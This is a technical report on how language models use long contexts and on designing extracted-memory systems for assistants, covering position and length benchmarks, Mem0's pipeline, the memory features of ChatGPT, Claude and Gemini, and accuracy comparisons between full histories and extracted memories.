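Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, reran the original set-ups of 50 widely cited findings about language models on a much larger panel of 20 models, released by eight developers between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend in effect size against release date. They call a finding expired if the trend leaves a fifth or less of the original effect by the end of September 2026. Twenty-two of the 50 had expired, including models' difficulty finding facts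 in the middle of long contexts.

That verdict applies to the trend, and Queen and Zou note that an expired effect can stay strong in individual models. A fifth of GPT-3.5-Turbo's 22-point drop would still be 4.4 points, about the gap that Claude-1.3 already had in 2023.

*Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, a Google study, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on much longer prompts and found that it answered accurately wherever the document sat, even when the prompt almost filled its context window. Each question required only a single stated fact, though, which is the easiest kind of recall.

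The size of the evidence also matters. Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Haystack*, found that models used short pieces of evidence best near the start of the prompt, while position mattered less for longer pieces. This pattern held as they added distractors. Their models are more than a year old, but the result is still relevant to testing an assistant because a user's passing remark is very short evidence. A test that hides whole documents may therefore miss a position effect that the real system has.

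### What multi-needle tests demand

The simplest length test, called needle in a haystack, hides one sentence in a long text and asks the model to find it. Chroma, which makes a search database, examined this test in a July 2025 report on what it called context rot. It ran 18 models and found that their accuracy became less reliable as the input grew. Two of the report's points about method still apply to newer models. First, the question in the original test shares words with the hidden sentence, so a model can succeed by matching words, but real questions often require it to connect different wordings. Second, a test shows the effect of length only if the task stays equally difficult as the input grows.

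Newer tests hide several needles. In MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution), the prompt is a long conversation in which the user makes the same request several times and gets a different response each time. For example, the user might ask for a poem about rivers eight times, among hundreds of other requests, and the model must then reproduce the third poem word for word. Because all eight poems fit the description, the model has to find them all and keep track of their order. The score measures how similar the model's text is to the right response. An assistant has a similar problem when a user has mentioned her yoga classes several times and only the latest mention counts.

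GraphWalks gives the model a list of the links in a network, and the model must name the points a given number of steps from a starting point. Searching for a phrase does not help, because the model can't tell which links matter until it has taken the earlier steps. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025), Stanford's leaderboard for long prompts, includes MRCR alongside tasks such as answering questions from two linked passages. Mai and Attia chose the tasks partly because recent models had not yet mastered many of them.

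### Scores at several hundred thousand tokens

The table gives percentage scores on the second version of MRCR with eight needles. The figures for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are from CodingFleet (2026), a vendor's blog. The Muse Spark figure is from a leaderboard, AnotherWrapper's *OpenAI MRCR v2 8-needle (256K-512K)* (2026), and the others are from *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison written in March.

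| Model | Prompt length in tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 256,000 to 512,000 | 98.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 512,000 to 1 million | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 512,000 to 1 million | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million | 24.5 |

The figures are second-hand and the prompt lengths differ, so small differences mean nothing, and Muse Spark's score can't be compared with the rest because its prompts were shorter. Large differences are still informative. The models listed for the longest prompts all accept about a million tokens, yet the best scores three times as high as the worst. GPT-5.5 doubled its predecessor's score, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored less than half as high as Opus 4.6. A team that moves to the next model in a family therefore can't assume it will handle long histories as well as the old one.

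GraphWalks can test the same model at two prompt lengths. Agentpedia quotes Anthropic's June 2026 figures, which are out of 100. On multi-step questions, which require following a chain of links between points, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 with prompts of 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with a million, while Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1. On simpler questions, which ask only for the points that link directly to a given point, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 with a million tokens, about 18 points higher than on the multi-step questions.

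Part of the drop between the two lengths may come from larger networks being harder at any length. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) controlled for this by cutting only text that was not evidence. One of the tests, BABILong, intersperses the text of old books with short statements about people moving between rooms and carrying objects, and the model must say where a person or object is. Arjmandi kept every such statement and trimmed the book text until a quarter of the prompt was left. In GraphWalks, Arjmandi removed only links that could not affect the answer. Each model answered the same questions from the full and the shortened prompts. The table gives the scores in per cent.

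| Model | BABILong, full | BABILong, a quarter | GraphWalks, full | GraphWalks, a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6 | 27.9 | 53.8 | 62.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5 | 42.9 | 70.0 | 70.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.5 | 73.3 | 70.1 | 66.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3 | 95.0 | 66.0 | 70.0 |

On BABILong, removing irrelevant text raised the two smaller models' scores by 8 and 10 points, and both 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 showed no measurable gain. On GraphWalks, where the test used only 50 problems, no change was statistically significant after Arjmandi corrected for multiple comparisons. The smaller models' results matter for memory systems because builders often choose a small, cheap model as the reader, and small models seem to lose the most from irrelevant text.

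The flat results for the larger models cover only moderate lengths. BABILong's prompts stopped at 32,000 tokens and the GraphWalks prompts at 200,000. On MRCR prompts of between 512,000 and a million tokens, Opus 4.7 scored 32.2%. Shortening the prompt did not always help. In Arjmandi's MRCR test, which used conversations of up to 180,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.6 scored 11 points lower without the irrelevant turns.

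### A test for one's own system

None of these tests uses the conversations, questions and instructions of a particular assistant. A team can measure both effects in its own system by adapting Liu and colleagues' design.

1. Write about 200 questions, each about a fact that a user stated once and never changed. Note which conversation contains the remark. Check that the reader answers correctly from that conversation alone and can't answer without it.
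2. Fill out the history to a fixed length with real conversations, with the users' consent, and include some on the same subject as the remark.
3. Insert the key conversation at the start, a quarter of the way through, in the middle, three quarters through and at the end. Leave the other conversations in the same order. Adjust the time stamps so that the dates still run forwards.
4. Ask the question with the same model, instructions and reasoning setting that the live system uses.
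5. Repeat at several lengths, adding or removing only conversations that don't matter to the question.

Facts that change need a separate run, because moving one remark past another changes which is the latest. In that run, the old and new remarks move together and stay in the same order.

The following invented results are for 200 questions, in per cent correct. With only the key conversation in the prompt, the reader scored 97%.

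| History length in tokens | Start | Quarter | Middle | Three quarters | End | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 95 | 94 | 94 | 93 | 95 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 92 | 89 | 86 | 88 | 91 | 6 |
| 400,000 | 88 | 81 | 78 | 80 | 87 | 10 |

The best position in each row shows the effect of length. The score there falls from 95% to 88% as the history grows, so the extra text lowers it by 7 points even when the remark is in the most favourable place. The last column shows the effect of position.

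The 6-point gap at 100,000 tokens could be due to chance. This can be tested by shuffling each question's five results among the five depths and recomputing the gap, a few thousand times. Shuffling removes any true effect of depth, so the recomputed gaps show what chance alone produces. If the results at any two depths differ on 24 of the 200 questions, chance produces an average gap of about 4 points, and a gap of 6.7 or more one time in twenty. A gap of 6 or more would occur about one time in ten, so the test would not establish a dip.

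The more common calculation, which compares only the start with the middle, inflates the difference here because the tester picked those two depths after seeing that they were the best and the worst. It gives 6 points, plus or minus 4.7, which seems to rule out zero. A tester can legitimately decide beforehand to compare the average of the two ends with the middle, since earlier research predicts that pattern. With the same data, that comparison gives 5.5 points, plus or minus 4.2, which is reasonable evidence of a dip.

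The 10-point gap at 400,000 tokens passes the stricter test. Even if the results at any two depths differed on 40 questions, chance would produce a gap of 8.6 points or more only one time in twenty. The team needs more questions to detect smaller gaps, and four times as many would halve the gap that chance produces.

The whole example takes 3,000 calls and 520 million input tokens. At the $1.25 per million that AnotherWrapper lists for Muse Spark 1.3, that costs $650 before any discount for prompt caching. A team could reduce the cost by running the two shorter lengths first, or by testing only the length its users' histories reach. The team should repeat the test whenever it changes the reader model.

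### Remedies and their evidence

Letting the model reason before it answers is the easiest remedy to apply. Li and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 with and without their reasoning modes, and accuracy varied less across the five positions when the models reasoned. They also examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning. Without reasoning, the model failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 38% of them and didn't pick out the most relevant document in 28%. A model makes the same mistakes when it finds "twice a week" in August and "three times a week" in November. Li and colleagues found no clear reason for the improvement in the remaining third.

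A plausible explanation for the flatter curve is that, by writing down the relevant passage while reasoning, a model puts that text at the end of its own context, where recent text has the most influence. However, the provider bills for the reasoning and the user waits for it. A cheaper option is to ask the model to copy out the relevant quotations first and then answer from them. *Make It Show Its Work First* (Bryson, 2026) recommends this for long documents, which go at the top of the prompt.

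Repeating the question before and after the history has weaker support. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, it helped with exact lookups but hardly at all with Wikipedia questions. It also interferes with prompt caching, because a new question at the top changes the start of every call.

Reordering the documents in a prompt helped older models a great deal. One method, attention sorting, records how much attention each document receives as the model begins its reply, moves the documents with the most attention to the end, and runs the model again. Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, tested it with prompts of about 28,000 tokens on two models built from Llama-2. One model's accuracy rose from 72.8% to 94.8% after a single sort. The other, which strongly favoured recent text, rose from 35.8% to 47.2% after one sort and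 to 70.7% after five. When the attention figures were corrected for position before a single sort, the second model reached only 55.8%, so position bias explains only part of the gain from repeated sorting.

Those results come from 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, and an automated research system designed and ran the experiments and wrote most of the paper. The method also needs access to the model's attention weights, which commercial providers don't offer to customers. A simpler option for developers who use a provider's API is to order the retrieved items by relevance, with the best ones next to the question. This suits memory strings that carry their own dates much better than a full history, where the order of the conversations helps the reader see which statement came last.

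Changing the model itself requires access to its weights. Hsieh and colleagues corrected the attention weights, which helped the open models they tried. Tang and colleagues mention a proposal to rescale the attention paid to the first tokens. Changes to the position encoding have mostly lengthened the context window, which does not by itself remove the bias. Developers had extended the window in this way for the model that neglected early text so badly in Tang and colleagues' experiment.

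The main remedy for the length effect is to send less text, and the benefit depends on what is left out. The smaller models Arjmandi tested gained 8 to 10 points on BABILong when the cut kept every needed statement. When Arjmandi instead deleted the middle of the prompt regardless of its content, leaving a quarter of the text, the needed statements survived in fewer than 1% of the samples and GPT-5.5's score fell by 61 points. An extractor also has to leave things out, and it does so before anyone knows what the user will ask.

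## Building an extracted memory, step by step

A remark goes through seven steps to get from the user's message to the reader model's prompt. The software cuts the conversation into segments, and an extractor writes short statements from each one. The software then adds dates and sources to the statements, compares them with those already stored, and indexes them. When the user asks a question, it retrieves the most relevant statements and places them in the prompt.

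Mem0 is a convenient design to follow because Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, who built it, published the steps in *Mem0* (2025), and Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit published the settings they used to test it. The table follows the yoga user's November remark through all seven stages twice.

| Stage | Handled well | Handled badly |
|---|---|---|
| Segment | "I go to yoga three times a week now, so keep those evenings free" | One segment ends "I go to yoga" and the next begins "three times a week now" |
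| Statement | "User attends yoga classes three times a week" | "User goes to yoga" |
| Date and source | The same, plus "said 30 November 2023, conversation 41" | The same, plus "1 December 2023" |
| Comparison | Finds "User attends yoga classes twice a week", said 11 August 2023, and keeps both | Finds "Yoga twice a week", judges that the new statement adds nothing, and ignores it |
| Index | Both strings, under the user's identifier | "Yoga twice a week" |
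| Retrieval | Both strings | "Yoga twice a week" |
| Prompt | Both strings with their dates, newest first | "Yoga twice a week" |
| Answer | Three times a week, up from twice in August | Twice a week |

The wording is invented, except for "Yoga twice a week", the text Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's system had stored when it answered the question incorrectly. They report only that the later change was never stored, so the right-hand column shows one way this could have happened.

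### Segments and statements

Chhikara and colleagues run the extractor after every exchange, meaning one user message and the assistant's response. A single exchange is often hard to understand alone. For example, "I go three times now" is unclear without the earlier messages. The extractor therefore also receives the ten preceding messages and a running summary of the conversation, which a separate process updates from time to time. It uses this context to interpret the exchange but writes statements only about the exchange.

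Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit processed finished conversations, so they could use larger segments of up to 8,000 characters. That is about 2,000 tokens, slightly less than one LongMemEval session.

Larger segments need fewer calls and give the extractor more context. But the extractor is also a language model, so the length effect applies to it too, and it is more likely to miss a remark about yoga in a long discussion of a working week. Cutting only between messages, and repeating the last few messages of one segment at the start of the next, would have prevented the bad cut in the table.

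The extractor in this test was GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap OpenAI model, set to low reasoning effort. It was instructed to write self-contained memories with the person's name, specific activities and exact dates where possible. Each memory has to be self-contained because the reader will see it without the statements that surrounded it. For example, "Goes three times a week now" would be useless next to nineteen memories on other subjects.

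The extractor produced 103,183 statements from 500 histories, or about 206 per history and four per session. They averaged 18 tokens, or around 13 words. The prompt specified a paragraph with a narrative structure, but GPT-5-nano seems largely not to have followed that instruction, so a builder should read a sample of the output before relying on the prompt.

The instructions also listed subjects to look for, including identity and self-acceptance, parenting, creative hobbies, mental health and career plans. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit took them from another project's evaluation of Mem0. The list seems better suited to friends catching up, as in the long two-person conversations of the LoCoMo benchmark, than to someone asking an assistant for help. Yoga for anxiety fell under mental health and self-care, but the system still missed the change. A team can check its own prompt by manually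 listing what a good assistant should remember from 50 real conversations, then counting how many of those items the extractor recorded.

One instruction excluded the assistant's messages, so the store could not help with questions about the assistant's earlier recommendations. Mem0 has since dropped this restriction. According to *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), Mem0's account of its April redesign, the extractor now gives assistant statements such as "I've booked your flight for March 3" the same weight as the user's.

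An extractor that processes one segment at a time also can't detect habits. In Mem0's example, a user orders from the same Thai restaurant every Friday for two months, and the store ends up with eight records of pad thai but no record that the user likes Thai food. Finding the pattern takes a second pass, in which a model processes the stored statements or many conversations together. Mem0 plans to add behavioural pattern matching, and OpenAI already runs a background process over many conversations in ChatGPT.

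### Dates and sources

Some statements need two dates, the day the user said it and the day the event happened. If a user says on a Friday that she went to a museum last Tuesday, the store should record that Tuesday as a calendar date.

Either the extractor or the reader can do the conversion. Chhikara and colleagues leave much of it to the reader. Their answering prompt gives the example of a memory dated 4 May 2022 that mentions a trip to India "last year", from which the reader should infer 2021. This works only if the time stamp is right. An overnight job may stamp everything with the day it ran, as in the bad column of the table. The error can be larger when a user moves years of old chats from one assistant to another, which Gemini now allows, according to Google's *Make the switch*. If the importer stamps those chats with the day of the import, every "last year" in them will be converted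 to the wrong year.

Converting at extraction is safer because the extractor has the surrounding words and the software can supply the original date. Storing both dates takes a few tokens. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit mention a system, Temporal Semantic Memory, that stores the two dates separately.

A habit needs more careful wording than an event. The November remark shows that she was going three times a week by 30 November, but not when she started, so a string that reads "started going three times a week on 30 November" would be false. If she later asks when she increased her classes, the best possible answer is some time between 11 August and 30 November.

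The source is a pointer to the message a statement was extracted from. LoCoMo's memory pipeline, as Chhikara and colleagues describe it, stores one with every statement. The pointer lets the software fetch the original passage when a statement is too terse, and lets the user see where a strange memory came from. A team that kept the transcripts can also redo the extraction if it later finds a better extractor.

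### Add, update, delete or ignore

When a new statement arrives, the store may already hold something on the same subject, such as "User attends yoga classes twice a week". In Mem0's 2025 design, the software fetches the ten stored strings closest in meaning to the new statement and gives them, with the statement, to a model that chooses one of four operations.

| New statement | Operation | Effect on the store |
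|---|---|---|
| "User is learning the cello" | Add | Gains a second string |
| "User attends yoga classes twice a week at a studio near work" | Update | The longer string replaces the old one |
| "User has given up yoga" | Delete | Loses the old string |
| "User does yoga two times a week" | Ignore | No change |

The difficult case is the new string "User attends yoga classes three times a week". The pseudocode that Chhikara and colleagues published for this step checks for contradictions before it checks for added detail. Three times a week contradicts the stored twice a week, so the operation is delete. The pseudocode then removes the old string but has no line that adds the new one. Followed literally, it would leave the store with no yoga frequency. A working system presumably adds the new string too, but anyone who builds from the published algorithm should check.

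The result is no better if the model overlooks the contradiction and chooses update, because the pseudocode replaces the old string only if the new one contains more information. The old string, "attends yoga twice a week to help with anxiety", has more detail than the new one, "attends yoga three times a week", so it would stay even though it is outdated.

Even a correct update erases the old frequency. Mem0's developers came to see this as the main fault of their first design. Their redesign replaces the two model calls with one that only adds facts, so the store keeps the old fact alongside the new one. In their example, a user moves from New York to San Francisco. If the store keeps both cities, the assistant can tell that "your old neighborhood" means one in New York. An independent code review, *Mem0*, found on 30 May 2026 that the open-source version had also switched to this method.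 That version still looks up similar strings first, to avoid duplicates and link related ones.

If a system adds memories without deleting old ones, retrieval has to find the current ones. According to Mem0's documentation, the number of memories will keep growing, and Mem0 relies on ranking to put current information first. That ranking has to use dates as well as meaning, because "twice a week" and "three times a week" match the yoga question almost equally well.

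The duplicate check can also go wrong when a fact changes back. Suppose she returns to two classes a week in January. A simple check finds August's "twice a week" already in the store and discards the January statement as a repeat. November's statement is still the newest in the store, so the assistant keeps answering "three times a week". To avoid this, the software can record the date the user last confirmed each statement, or compare a new statement only with the current one on that subject.

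A third policy keeps the old string but marks it as no longer current. In the yoga case, "twice a week" would get an end date of 30 November. The reader can then answer questions about the present and the past, and the software can leave expired strings out of the prompt unless the question concerns the past. The weak point is the model that decides which strings have expired, because it has to recognise that "three times a week" replaces "twice a week" but "also does Pilates on Sundays" does not.

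### From the store to the prompt

To index their strings for embedding search, Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit used an OpenAI embedding model to turn each one into a list of 1,536 numbers. They stored these lists in pgvector, an extension of the PostgreSQL database, and added an HNSW index, which links neighbouring items so that a search can skip most of the store and still usually find the closest ones.

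With only about 206 strings for each person, the software could compare the question with every one of them without a noticeable delay. An approximate index becomes useful when thousands of users share a database, but the software must then filter by user. If the database searches first and filters afterwards, most of the closest strings may belong to other people, and the reader may get three strings instead of twenty. Forgetting the filter is much worse, because it puts one user's personal information into another user's prompt.

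For each question, the system returned the 20 strings closest in meaning, about a tenth of the average store. A fixed number is simple to implement, but the reader gets 20 strings even when none are relevant, such as when the question is about a phone number the user never mentioned. A minimum similarity score strict enough to remove irrelevant strings may also remove a relevant remark that the user phrased oddly.

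The right number of items to retrieve also depends on the update policy. If the store keeps every version of every fact, old statements about yoga can take up all 20 places. In its 2026 benchmarks, Mem0 retrieves up to 200 items per question, totalling just under 7,000 tokens on average, compared with about 1,000 in Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's test.

Mem0 now combines embedding search, keyword search and a search for the people, places and things named in the question, and merges their rankings into one. It found that "what meetings did I attend?" failed to match "attending a meeting" because the keyword search treated the two verb forms as different words. Reducing both to a common form fixed this.

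The last stage is the prompt. In Chhikara and colleagues' version, the prompt gives the reader the retrieved strings with their time stamps, along with instructions to look for direct evidence, work out relative dates, and prefer the most recent memory when two contradict each other. Preferring recent strings gives the right answer in the yoga case, but it can mislead. If she says on 7 December that she managed only one class that week because of a cold, the newest string about yoga frequency describes an exception. The extractor can prevent this by including the week and the reason in the string, as in "attended one yoga class in the week of 4 December because of a cold".

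The builder also has to account for information missing from the memory. The prompt can state that the strings are only a selection, so that the reader model answers that it has no record of a phone number instead of claiming that the user never gave one.

### Other things to store

The table shows what five designs other than short dated strings might store after the November remark. The wording is again invented.

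| Design | What the store holds |
|---|---|
| Rewritten profile | "She does yoga three times a week, up from twice in the summer, partly for anxiety." |
| Dated graph | User, attends, yoga classes: twice a week until 30 November 2023, three times a week since |
| Linked notes | A November note tagged "exercise" and "anxiety", with a link to the August note |
| Tiers | "Yoga: three times a week" in a short working memory, and all transcripts outside the prompt |
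| Raw transcripts | The conversation of 30 November, cut into searchable passages |

A rewritten profile is a single summary that goes into every prompt. It needs no retrieval, so if it mentions the user's broken ankle, the assistant has that information even when the question is only about the weekend. But the profile has to stay short, and a model rewrites it repeatedly. A detail dropped in one rewrite is missing from all later versions unless the model returns to the transcripts each time. MemoryBank, an early system that Chhikara and colleagues describe, combines a user profile with event summaries and conversation logs. It strengthens memories when it recalls them and lets them fade when it doesn't. This keeps the store small, but a nut allergy that comes up once a year would also fade.

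A dated graph stores people, places and things as points and the relations between them as links. Zep, a commercial memory service, records when each fact is valid, so an old fact stays in the graph with an end date. Chhikara and colleagues built a graph version of Mem0 that also marks outdated links as invalid. To answer a question, this version finds the things the question names and follows their links in both directions. It also compares the whole question with the text of each link.

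Graphs suit questions about how people and events are connected, but a link such as "user, attends, yoga" has no obvious place for "three times a week", so the builder must add one. Graphs can also be large. For conversations of about 26,000 tokens, Chhikara and colleagues measured 7,000 tokens of memory stored as plain strings, 14,000 in the graph version of their own system, Mem0, and more than 600,000 in Zep's graph, which keeps a summary at every node as well as facts on the links. They also found that Zep often failed on questions asked right after loading but did much better some hours later, probably because it was still building the graph in the background. Mem0 competes with Zep, so both measurements are worth repeating before buying either.

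A-MEM borrows from the Zettelkasten, a method of keeping linked index cards. For each new memory, a model writes a note with keywords, tags and a description of its context. The system then finds similar notes, and the model decides which to link. The model can also revise the older notes. In the yoga case, it might add to the August note that the user has since increased her classes, which a later reader would need to know. But revising can also corrupt an old note that was right.

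MemGPT treats the context window the way a computer treats its fast memory. The prompt holds the instructions, the recent messages and a small working memory that the model can edit. Everything else, including complete transcripts, stays outside, and the model calls search functions to bring parts of it in. The model can search again if its first attempt finds only the August remark. But this works only if the model searches in the first place. The need to search is obvious when the user asks about yoga classes, but nothing in a question about weekend plans suggests looking for a broken ankle.

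The simplest design does no extraction. The software splits the transcripts into passages, indexes them and retrieves the best matches verbatim. This avoids losing remarks during extraction, but retrieval can still miss them, and every passage includes unrelated text. Chhikara and colleagues tried passages of 128 to 8,192 tokens, retrieving one or two at a time. Two passages of 256 tokens worked best, but Mem0's extracted strings still scored higher. The comparison favours Mem0 because its reader received about 1,764 tokens of memory, against roughly 500 in the two passages.

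A related method, ReadAgent, keeps a short summary of each segment and fetches the original text of the segments that look relevant. It combines the small size of extracted memory with the detail of a transcript, but it needs an extra step before each answer.

### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a post from June 2026, describes two changes since 2024 to what ChatGPT stores. The first version, saved memories, was a list that the model wrote during conversations, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip. Details the user mentioned only in passing tended to be lost. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that writes memories from past chats. It worked alongside the list because OpenAI did not consider it good enough to stand alone. The June 2026 version is built on dreaming, and users can read and correct a summary of the memories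 it has written.

Dreaming also revises memories as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. With a store of fixed strings, the reader would have to work this out from the date. OpenAI reports better recall and more current answers but doesn't publish the format of the memories, the number of tokens that reach the prompt, or the rule for keeping an older value such as "twice a week".

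According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's own instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region. It searches the history only when context seems likely to help. The summary that users see is incomplete, and so is the list of sources that may appear under a response. Some users can switch back to the older list. A developer who wants to copy ChatGPT's memory can therefore learn its general design from OpenAI, but not its settings.

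Anthropic has moved in nearly the opposite direction, from a periodic summary to separate items. Claude's earlier memory was a single summary that Anthropic's software rewrote every 24 hours and added to each new chat outside a project. Since August 2026, Claude has saved individual topics during the chat. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes these as short files that the user can read, edit or delete. If a user says in the morning that a deadline has moved, a new chat that afternoon can use the new date. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's tool for longer tasks, shares this memory when it runs in the cloud.

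Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a second way to retrieve past information, in which Claude searches old conversations on paid plans. The search appears in the chat as a tool call. Because the transcripts are searchable alongside the extracted memory, Claude may still find a detail that never became a topic. Each project has its own memory, and a search inside a project covers only that project. Neither page explains whether every topic file enters each new chat or only the relevant ones.

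By default, Claude doesn't save topics about health, religion, politics and similar subjects. Anthropic gives a gluten allergy as an example of what Claude can remember if the user changes this setting. Claude would therefore not have saved the nut allergy that the user mentioned once in August unless she had already turned the setting on. Turning it on later would not add the old remark, though on a paid plan a search of past chats might still find it.

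Google's Gemini relies more on fetching original material when the user asks. In *Building Personal Intelligence*, Venkatachary (2026) writes that a user's emails and photos are often orders of magnitude larger than the model's one-million-token context window. The software therefore selects and condenses the relevant pieces for each request, which Google calls context packing. When a user asks for restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip, Gemini searches recent emails for the booking and looks up earlier restaurant reservations to judge the user's taste. Most of this material isn't conversation, so the model may have to infer a preference from a receipt or photo instead of extracting it from something the user said. To save time, Gemini answers general questions without this search.

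Gemini also uses past chats and instructions that the user has written, according to Google's help page on the feature. Users can type in facts for it to keep (Google, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*). Google has renamed the past-chats feature "memory", and its help pages now list a memory summary that users can view and manage. By June 2026, Gemini Live, the voice mode, could also use these memories, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info* (2026).

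## Measuring accuracy: full histories against extracted memories

A capable model that can fit the whole history into its context window usually answers more questions correctly from that history than from extracted memories. Testers outside the companies that sell memory systems have measured gaps of more than 30 points. With weaker models the gap is smaller, and extracted memories sometimes do better. Companies that sell memory systems now publish scores above 90% for their own products.

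In each test, the testers load a set of past conversations, ask questions with known answers, and have another model judge whether each response matches the reference answer. The score is the percentage of responses the judge accepts, so it depends on the conversations, the model answering the questions and the judge as well as on the memory.

### Three benchmarks and their flaws

The table gives the sizes of the question sets that Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit used.

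| Benchmark | Histories | Mean tokens per history | Questions | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval | 500 | 101,600 | 500 | A user and an assistant |
| LoCoMo | 10 | 16,000 | 1,986 | Two people who know each other |
| PersonaMem v2 | 222 | 23,000 | 589 | A user and a chatbot |

Wu and colleagues built LongMemEval by generating about 1,000 questions of each type and keeping around one in twenty after heavy editing. For each question, they shuffled the conversations containing the evidence among unrelated ones, half of them simulated and half from two public collections of chats. GPT-4o judged the answers. On a sample, it agreed with human graders at least 97% of the time, except on some preference and abstention questions, where agreement was 90%.

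The 500 questions are spread over seven types, so there are few of each. Only 30 are preference questions, which Pakhomov and colleagues say gives a margin of error of about 18 points either way. They also object that the public chats differ in style from the evidence conversations, so a model might pick out the right conversation by its style.

Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024) introduced LoCoMo in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*. In each of its conversations, two friends talk about their lives over about 27 sessions. LoCoMo has 1,986 questions, according to *LycheeMemory V2* (2026), but most testers drop the 446 adversarial ones, whose answers aren't in the conversation. *AMA* (2026) divides the remaining 1,540 into 841 that need a single fact (single-hop), 282 that need several facts combined (multi-hop), 321 about time, and 96 that need general knowledge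 as well as the conversation (open-domain).

LoCoMo has only ten dialogues, each with about 150 questions, so a system that mishandles one dialogue can lose up to a tenth of its score. *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) found 99 wrong reference answers among the 1,540 questions, so a system that answered everything correctly would score about 93.6% with a strict judge. The actual judge was lenient and accepted up to 63% of answers that the auditors had deliberately made wrong. Differences between systems that score in the nineties on LoCoMo therefore mean very little.

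LoCoMo also doesn't test whether a system can keep track of facts that change, as Zep has complained, or recall an assistant's advice, since its conversations include no assistant. LongMemEval tests both, but penfieldlabs regard it as more of a context window test than a memory test, because its standard histories fit inside current context windows. That matters less here, because this report compares using the context window with using a memory.

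*PersonaMem-v2* (2025) covers 1,000 simulated users and more than 300 kinds of conversation, with questions about preferences that users show but don't state. It reports that success depended on reasoning, not on handling longer contexts or memorising. A long history should therefore reduce accuracy less on this benchmark than on LongMemEval.

### The same reader with and without extraction

Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit ran all three benchmarks in March 2026. One system retrieved 20 Mem0 memory strings for each question, and the others read the full history. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

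| Benchmark | Memory strings, GPT-5-mini | Full history, GPT-5-mini | Full history, GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval | 49.0 | 82.4 | 48.2 |
| LoCoMo | 57.7 | 92.9 | 81.7 |
| PersonaMem v2 | 62.5 | 69.8 | 60.5 |

GPT-5-mini is the reader in the first two columns of scores, so the difference between them comes from the text it received. It scored 33 points lower on LongMemEval and 35 points lower on LoCoMo when given extracted memory strings instead of full conversations. GPT-OSS-120B, a weaker open model from OpenAI, read the same LongMemEval histories as GPT-5-mini and scored 34 points lower. On that benchmark, changing the reader affected the score about as much as replacing full histories with extracted memories.

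Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit didn't give GPT-OSS-120B the memory strings, so the experiment can't show whether a weak reader does better with them. GPT-5-mini was also the judge, and judges may favour responses from their own model family. That could inflate GPT-5-mini's lead over GPT-OSS-120B, but it can't easily explain the gap between the two GPT-5-mini columns. The LoCoMo scores cover all 1,986 questions, including the adversarial ones that Chhikara and colleagues left out because those questions had no reference answers, so the scores aren't comparable with other published LoCoMo results.

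The gap on PersonaMem v2 is only 7 points. On 589 questions that is probably more than chance, but the memory system's 2-point lead over GPT-OSS-120B may not be. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit suggest that extraction suits this benchmark because preferences and habits are stable facts that fit in a short string. The next study casts doubt on that explanation, since Mem0 did very badly on preferences in it. PersonaMem's short histories and its dependence on reasoning may explain the small gap equally well.

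### Three errors, and others like them

Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit presented three LongMemEval questions that the full history got right and the memory system got wrong. Earlier sections covered two of them, in which the extractor dropped the dates of museum visits and the new frequency of yoga classes never reached the store. In the third, the user asked for her previous occupation, which was marketing specialist at a startup. The store held "Previously managed a team of interns at a startup", and the system answered that she had managed interns. The extractor had kept one of her duties but lost her job title, which a reader could recover only by connecting her remark about the interns with earlier messages.

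The memory strings were about a thirtieth the length of the original text, so losses of this kind are unsurprising. But three examples don't show how often each error happened, or how often retrieval missed a fact that was in the store. Part of the gap comes from the set-up, because the extractor ignored the assistant's messages and some LongMemEval questions are about them.

The table adds failures that other testers have observed and gives the stage at which each one happens.

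| Stage | Failure | Observed case |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Skips a passing remark | Coze in 2024, Wu and colleagues |
| Extraction | Drops the date | Museum visits, Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit |
| Extraction | Keeps an activity and loses the role | Previous job, Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit |
| Extraction | Leaves out the time stamp despite instructions | ChatGPT's memory, Chhikara and colleagues |
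| Update | Misses a change | Yoga classes, Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit |
| Update | Alters a correct record while compressing | ChatGPT in 2024, Wu and colleagues |
| Retrieval | Finds only some of several needed facts | Mem0 on questions with six pieces of evidence, Pakhomov and colleagues |
| Reading | Answers wrongly from the right text | 15 to 19% of all LongMemEval questions, Wu and colleagues |

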